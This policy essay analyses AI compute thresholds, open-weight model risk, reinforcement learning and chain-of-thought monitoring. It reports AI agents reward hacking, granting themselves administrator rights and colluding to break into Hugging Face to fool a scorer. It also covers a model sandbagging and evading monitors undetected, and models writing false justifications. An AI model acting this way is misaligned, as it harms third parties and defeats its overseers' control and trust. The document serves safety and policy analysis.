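Open models bring benefits that closed ones can't easily match, and AISI lists their uses as well as warning about their risks. A hospital or company can run one without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Free models also give customers an alternative to the largest American companies.

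These models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

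Some dangerous tasks still seem to need a frontier model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's open model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that gave full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a network without active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

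By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 per exploit. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but it is still a practical form of attack.

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models preparation time, during which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But the lag is four to seven months, which may be too short for many organisations to update their systems, so an open model that falls below a compute threshold can matter even if it is behind the frontier.

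### How much a threshold could be blamed for

A threshold could increase the spread of capable models by giving developers a reason to make them with less compute. The compute estimates offer little support for this, since none of the eight open models used more than about half of the EU's compute threshold.

Chinese developers also have stronger reasons to economise. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies have a combined revenue about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, links distillation to chip shortages and to Beijing's wish for cheap AI in manufacturing.

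Even if thresholds noticeably sped up efficiency research, capable models would spread only slightly sooner. At the threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 25 months. If thresholds made efficiency research 10% faster, which is more than any evidence so far suggests, the same fall would take about 23 months, and the models would spread about two months sooner.

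The stronger complaint is that thresholds leave out models that a better rule would cover. An EU threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have included all eight open models, and their developers would have had to assess and reduce systemic risks before offering them in Europe. That might have delayed some releases or led to better safety training. But that threshold would not have stopped a developer from publishing the weights elsewhere, or covered a model as small as Qwen 3.5 Flash.

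In California, a lower compute threshold would have even less effect on a company like Z.ai, because the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks also doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web. Thresholds can be blamed for the spread of these models only in comparison with a stricter law, because the models would have spread just as freely with no law at all.

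Strict rules above a threshold could even slow the spread if they lead companies to keep their strongest models private, because competitors would have less to distil. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for slowing American development, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to learn from. But the same restrictions would also delay defenders' access to the strongest models, leaving them less time to prepare.

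## What a shift to reinforcement learning and inference means for safety

Suppose a threshold leads some developers to train smaller base models and make up the difference with reinforcement learning (RL) and more computation per answer. Whether this makes AI more dangerous depends on what they would have built otherwise. The fair comparison is with an equally capable model that gets more of its ability from a larger pre-training run. That model would also go through some RL, so the shift changes only how much each method contributes.

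### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned a high score more likely, whether or not the developer wanted it. If a model finds a way to score well without doing the task and the grader misses it, training reinforces the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. Pre-training carries less of this risk because the model only predicts existing text and takes no actions that a grader could misjudge.

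OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives examples from the company's own training. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it into its answer, and the grader rewarded the agent. Another agent had to set the time of a post on a simulated social media site, which offered no way to do so. It gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time, and also earned a reward.

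OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from the training runs behind the model most involved in the Hugging Face incident. It found that cheating had become more common as training went on, and that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased in one run. Most of the cheating was mild, such as looking up answers on public websites. Developers often want a model to find shortcuts, so OpenAI finds it hard to decide which ones to penalise.

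### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, this kind of behaviour led to a break-in at another company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit security flaws, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

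Both reports conclude that the agents were trying to get passing scores, but they disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. The second account has better support, because the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of making contact. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so finding more would have helped them little. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score without attacking anyone.

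The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway, because they expected the results to help other agents cheat and were generally inclined to help them. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may be too charitable. They had six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

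Their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for RL's role comes from OpenAI. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents. An earlier message board was available during its training, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. This makes RL a likely cause, but OpenAI didn't compare the model with one that had more pre-training and less RL, so nobody knows how much the balance between them mattered. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular RL runs reinforced such behaviour.

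The test itself contributed, since 198 of its 898 tasks are ones that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Inference also contributed, because models were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. Some agents had token budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. A larger budget helps a model solve harder problems, but it also gives a stuck model more time to look for a way round the rules.

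Model size doesn't seem to explain the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Developers can also train against reward hacking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI credits the drop to changes in its pre-training data and in its grading during RL. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model that doesn't fail in tests may still be unreliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

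### What outsiders can see

A very large pre-training run needs many chips in one place and sometimes its own power plant, so a government can learn about it before the model exists. Toby Ord points out in his essay for Forethought that developers can spread inference across many sites. That makes it harder for governments to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres, and weakens any influence they have through approving power plants.

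Better algorithms leave even less for outsiders to see, because a new RL method may exist only in a company's code and a few researchers' heads. Even investigators who worked inside OpenAI had to publish without some details of how it trained its internal model, because the company redacted them to protect its intellectual property. Methods for getting more out of a finished model can instead spread too easily. Goemans and colleagues note that once someone publishes how to build a strong system around a model, anyone can copy it.

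Ord also warns that if a company uses inference to train ever better models and keeps them internal, neither the public nor policymakers can try them. Policymakers would then have less reason to act early, and a later release would come as more of a shock. He recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones.

### Reading what a model writes

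Reasoning models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which gives them one safety advantage over earlier models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It cautions that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that this opportunity to monitor models may be fragile.

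The Hugging Face incident supports them. The agents were often explicit about their plans, and their readable reasoning helped investigators afterwards, but it did not prevent the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is the company's own reconstruction, made with hindsight. At the time, it mostly monitored internal coding work. Staff had also noticed agents exchanging messages in May, and in June the on-call team investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

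Some reassuring evidence about RL in particular came out in early 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't do this would struggle to hide a plan from a monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. RL on tasks with checkable answers had reduced this control more than tenfold.

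Six months later, in September, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the company's monitors catching it. Forkast reports that Astra's control score was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same length of reasoning. These scores may not be comparable with the one from March.

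OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so it seems less likely to misbehave but harder to catch if it does. OpenAI treats monitoring as a backup in case alignment training fails, and that backup is getting weaker. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and a member of OpenAI's technical staff at the time, called himself "deeply worried" and said that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

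Reading a model's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the result, and other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helped. Exame also describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint, so reward hacking can also make written reasoning less trustworthy.

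### Whether more pre-training would be easier to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It measures two model abilities that make monitoring harder. The first is reasoning without writing anything down, which improves as the base model gets better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. The second is controlling what it writes, which RL and training on model-generated data can increase.

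On present evidence, a larger pre-training run would therefore weaken monitoring too, because the model could do more of its reasoning unseen. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect and expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The finding about RL seems to conflict with the one from March, but the earlier result concerned tasks with checkable answers, and other kinds of RL may have a different effect.

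The search for efficiency adds another risk. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", which passes data through the same group of layers several times before the model writes anything. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but the repeated passes leave no text to read. Developers under pressure to save compute, whether from customers or from a compute threshold, have a reason to use it more.

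OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's November study partly supports him, although it also lists some architectural changes among the causes. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries that other developers will go further, and wants an industry standard for readable reasoning. The technique has one safety benefit, because competitors can't easily distil reasoning that a model never writes down.

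Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This stage made reasoning easier to monitor in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. It is unknown whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

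### The cost of running a model

Ord also takes comfort in how much inference new models may need. After a large training run, a developer can use the same chips to run "millions" of copies of the new model, by the estimate of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If the model needs 100 times as much inference to reach the same ability, the developer can run only 1% as many. The first systems to match people at a job might also cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. But 1% of a million copies is still 10,000, and about 700 agents were enough for the attack on Hugging Face.

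Stolen weights are also less valuable when each answer takes more computation. A thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. An answer that would normally cost 0.14 cents, as in the earlier example, costs 14 cents if it needs 100 times the computation. At that price, a million answers a day would cost about $51 million a year. That would deter someone hoping to run a rival service, but not a criminal with one target who needs only a thousand answers, which would cost $140.

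Ord applies this argument to open-weight models and expects them to become both less useful and less dangerous. Goemans and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that more inference narrows the gap between open and closed models and gives malicious users a reason to choose open ones. Both can be right because they make different comparisons. Ord compares two equally capable models, of which the one that needs more inference is less attractive to a thief or a criminal. Goemans and colleagues consider a model that anyone can already download, which becomes more dangerous with a new way of using inference. Their argument matters more for the weights already in circulation.

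Heavy inference also concentrates capability among people who can pay for it. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its model that used the most inference, whereas customers had previously got much the same quality for about a dollar a day. If the most dangerous uses need large amounts of rented computing power, cloud companies may notice them, and Goemans and colleagues list oversight of cloud services among the measures that could complement rules for models. This would work best against large operations, because a few hundred dollars of computing looks like ordinary business. It would also miss people who use their own chips.

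### Harms of the technique and harms of the rule

These risks count against a compute threshold only if it leads developers to use more RL or inference than they otherwise would. Suppose a developer would have spent 25% of its training compute on RL without a law and spends 30% because of one. Only the risk added by the extra five percentage points is then due to the law. For the largest developers, the evidence suggests that the difference is close to zero, since RL was profitable anyway and counts towards the threshold. A threshold gives developers a clearer reason to use more inference, which doesn't count, but they then have to pay for the extra compute with every answer.

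The Hugging Face incident is therefore evidence about the dangers of RL and long-running agents. It isn't evidence that compute thresholds cause those dangers, because nothing in either report suggests that a compute law influenced how OpenAI trained the model.

If developers would have shifted to RL anyway, the threshold's fault is that it covers too few models. A model trained mostly through RL may be just as likely to cheat at 9 × 10^25 FLOP as at 1.1 × 10^26, but California requires its developer to publish a report on it only at the higher figure. Repealing the threshold would remove that developer's duties without making models below the threshold any safer. Developers can reduce reward hacking with better graders and closer monitoring under any compute rule. To close the gap in coverage, legislators would have to change which models or companies the law applies to.

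## Rules that depend less on how a model was trained

Legislators who want to cover capable models trained with little compute can lower the threshold, count more kinds of computation, or base duties on a developer's size or a model's test results. Each option gives developers a different criterion to avoid meeting.

### A lower threshold for large developers

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that the US government regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

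According to EconoTimes, David Sacks objected on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers that better-funded laboratories could absorb more easily. The framework's definition avoids most of this problem. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP meets the compute test, but the rules would apply to it only if it also spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which is over 60 times the cost of the training run. Sacks's objection applies better to the EU's threshold, which uses the same number without a test of company size.

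He also argued, correctly, that the lower number would cover less capable systems, but their developers would be large companies. The ten-person compliance team in the earlier estimate would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.6% of that amount, although the independent evaluations that Anthropic proposes would add to this.

A lower compute threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less compute. It proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

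The framework's reporting rules may matter more than its numerical threshold. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outside users, and on any substantially riskier model it uses internally. It couldn't leave out a distilled student model just because training it took little compute, or a strong teacher model just because it was kept private. The state laws on transparency reports allow both omissions.

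### Tests of the developer's size

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for basing regulation on the developer instead of the model. This would remove much of the regulatory incentive to choose one training method over another. A company's total research spending includes the experiments, failed runs and teacher models that a single model's compute total leaves out, so moving work between these categories wouldn't lower that spending.

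Companies would have other ways to stay below a size test, and these would involve accountants and lawyers more than researchers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a worry that companies might arrange their operations to avoid SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. California limits this by counting affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total. Anthropic's test counts only revenue from AI, so a company that builds AI into a search engine or office software would have to decide how much of its sales to include.

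The main weakness of a size test is that small companies can build strong models. Z.ai, for example, is far below California's revenue threshold, yet its GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading closed models. In comments on California's draft report on frontier AI policy, LawAI, a legal research organisation, favoured compute thresholds combined with other measures over thresholds based on the developer. It argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk or benefit the policy addresses.

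The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, uses both kinds of test. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting fine-tuning and RL, and places extra duties on those with more money. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The table follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

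| Developer with a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public safety framework, yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

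The bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards these totals, so a developer just above $1 billion could drop to the lower tier by cutting safety work. Legislators could prevent this by excluding that spending.

Developers would also have more reason to avoid the bill's compute threshold than California's. Penalties reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. The penalties and the suspension power raise D in the decision rule D > V + S, but a developer avoids them all by keeping every model it trains below 10^26 operations, however much it spends.

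The next table applies four sets of rules to some invented developers. The figures for revenue and AI spending are yearly.

| Developer | Largest model | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million revenue, $50 million spending | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| $20 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
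| $10 billion revenue, $10 billion spending | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| $10 billion revenue, $10 billion spending | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, all tiers |

The company in the last two rows could avoid the American rules by cutting its largest run by less than a fifth. To avoid Anthropic's framework, it would have to cut that run by more than 90% or give up most of its business. This difference matters in practice if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, because a developer in the third row's position can then stay near the frontier.

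### Counting more kinds of computation

Legislators could instead keep compute as the trigger and adjust a model's compute total for methods that save training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjustments for fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and heavy inference. They acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings.

They found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore recommended that the US government count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute under the federal order, which they considered unclear on this point. The current EU and state rules already count all of a developer's own fine-tuning, so a 15% cut-off would weaken them. It would exclude RL like R1-Zero's, which greatly improved the model's reasoning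 with far less compute.

Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and training it further, so that the larger model starts with what the smaller one has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. A regulator could adjust for the saving like this:

adjusted compute = compute used / (1 − share saved)

Suppose a developer uses a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a small model and expand it. If this method saves 20% of the compute, the adjusted total is 7.5 × 10^25, below the American threshold. If it saves 76%, the adjusted total is 2.5 × 10^26, well above the threshold. The regulator would have to choose a figure from this range, and the developer could reasonably dispute the choice. The proposed tenfold adjustment for distilled models has the same problem, since many student models save much less than that.

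Inference is even harder to account for. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume a model using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference usually matches one trained with about 100 times as much compute. If regulators applied that rate to the inference a model could potentially use, any model trained with 10^23 FLOP would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold would exclude almost no general-purpose models.

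Regulators would therefore have to consider how much inference people use. But the developer doesn't know this when it trains the model, and customers can change it later. Ansari adds that companies rent chips for training in long, large jobs that a cloud provider can link to a customer, while inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, often sent by programs. Monitoring those requests also intrudes more on users' privacy.

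Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference and found that cloud and AI companies already sell or use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove controls built into it. Strict rules on commercial inference could push the most concerning users to run open-weight models on their own chips, where the rules are hardest to apply.

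Adjustments for particular methods would also encourage developers to switch to methods without one. Pistillo and Villalobos mention compression and scaffolding, the software around a model, as further techniques to study. If distillation carried a tenfold adjustment, a developer might instead choose a more efficient architecture that carried none, such as the recurrent depth used in part of GPT-6 Astra. This would save compute but could make the model's reasoning harder to read, which would be worse for safety than distillation.

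### Triggers based on tested capability

A capability test treats two equally able models alike, whether a developer used pre-training, distillation or RL to make them, so it removes the legal reason to prefer one method over another. The EU already has such a rule. The AI Act's criterion for systemic risk is high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can therefore also designate models below that threshold.

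Scores are difficult to use in a legal test because they depend on how the tester runs the model, as AISI's results with larger token limits show. The test would have to specify the token limit and tools, or developers could choose a low limit and basic tools and report lower scores. It would also need updating as outsiders discover better ways of using models after release.

Developers would have some reason to make models look weaker. The simplest way would be to put less effort into finding the best prompts and tools for the test. A model might also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to. A government could keep the questions secret to make it harder to train against the test, but developers would then find it harder to predict whether their models would be covered.

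Some of the redirection could be useful, though. If the test measured help with biological weapons, a developer could stay below the line by removing dangerous material from the training data. That would make the model safer without making it worse at most of what customers pay for. If the test measured general ability, developers could stay below the line only by selling weaker models or hiding how capable their models are.

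Timing is also a problem, because nobody can fully test a model before training it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 applies at a later stage, inviting developers to voluntarily give the government access to covered frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). If access became compulsory and delayed releases, a month's wait could cost a leading developer about $100 million, as in the earlier example. Companies would then have a much stronger reason to stay below whatever threshold determined which models the government tested.

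### Thresholds that move

LawAI expects any threshold to become obsolete and recommends definitions that governments can update quickly and regularly. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, which adjust parts of a law without a full legislative process. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

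California's process is slower. Legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust SB 53 by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the law as passed, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and the Legislature decides whether to act on them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider: developers should be able to tell early, preferably before training, whether the law covers them; the definition should be simple; and outsiders should be able to verify who meets it. A compute threshold satisfies the first two conditions better than a capability test does, but it satisfies the third only if someone can check the developer's total compute.

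The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years and take improvements in algorithms into account, even though such improvements are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, so a state couldn't compensate by setting a lower threshold of its own.

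Anthropic has turned its framework into a draft federal bill, which would override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi, calls the bill reasonable but says its rulemaking powers are "almost nonexistent" compared with those in the FRONTIER Act. If regulators lacked such powers, Congress would have to correct an outdated threshold itself.

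A threshold could instead adjust automatically. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a draft of SB 1047 from May 2024 that covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the equivalent figure in 2026 would be about 1.1 × 10^25. A developer couldn't escape this rule by finding a better algorithm, because that would also lower the threshold. But the developer would have to predict the model's test scores before training it. The final bill used a fixed number.

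A rule could also cover models whose training compute is within a certain distance of the largest training run's. On Epoch AI's list from June 2025, a threshold at a tenth of the largest total, Grok 3's, would have covered at least six of the 25 models with compute estimates. A relative threshold would also limit the steep growth in covered models that Crowell & Moring report for the fixed American threshold.

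A threshold set relative to the largest training run would fall if the whole industry moved to smaller runs. A single developer could still stay under it by using much less compute than the largest run, but its model would be weaker unless its methods were better. The developer would also need to know how much compute its competitors used, which companies rarely publish, and a competitor's larger run could raise the threshold while the developer's own training was under way.

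### California's report and the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, California's AI safety law, and in November he released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the report found that, because of its compute threshold, the law did not cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

Even with a lower compute threshold, SB 53 would not have covered the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes a high bar for reporting.

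According to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the report's recommendations would require developers to disclose cases in which they lose control of a model, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. CalMatters lists other proposals, including licences for auditors and possibly having state officials, rather than AI companies, assign the auditors' work. It lists no change to the 10^26 threshold.

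A California proposal could make the compute threshold less important. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators applied this literally, no company could avoid the standards by using less compute. But the rules would also reach the small firms that Sacks worries about, so legislators would probably have to vary the duties by size or risk.

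Neither federal proposal would guarantee a report of a similar attack by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if nobody was injured, but only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold but covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, though a company could dispute whether the agents' conduct in July met that definition.
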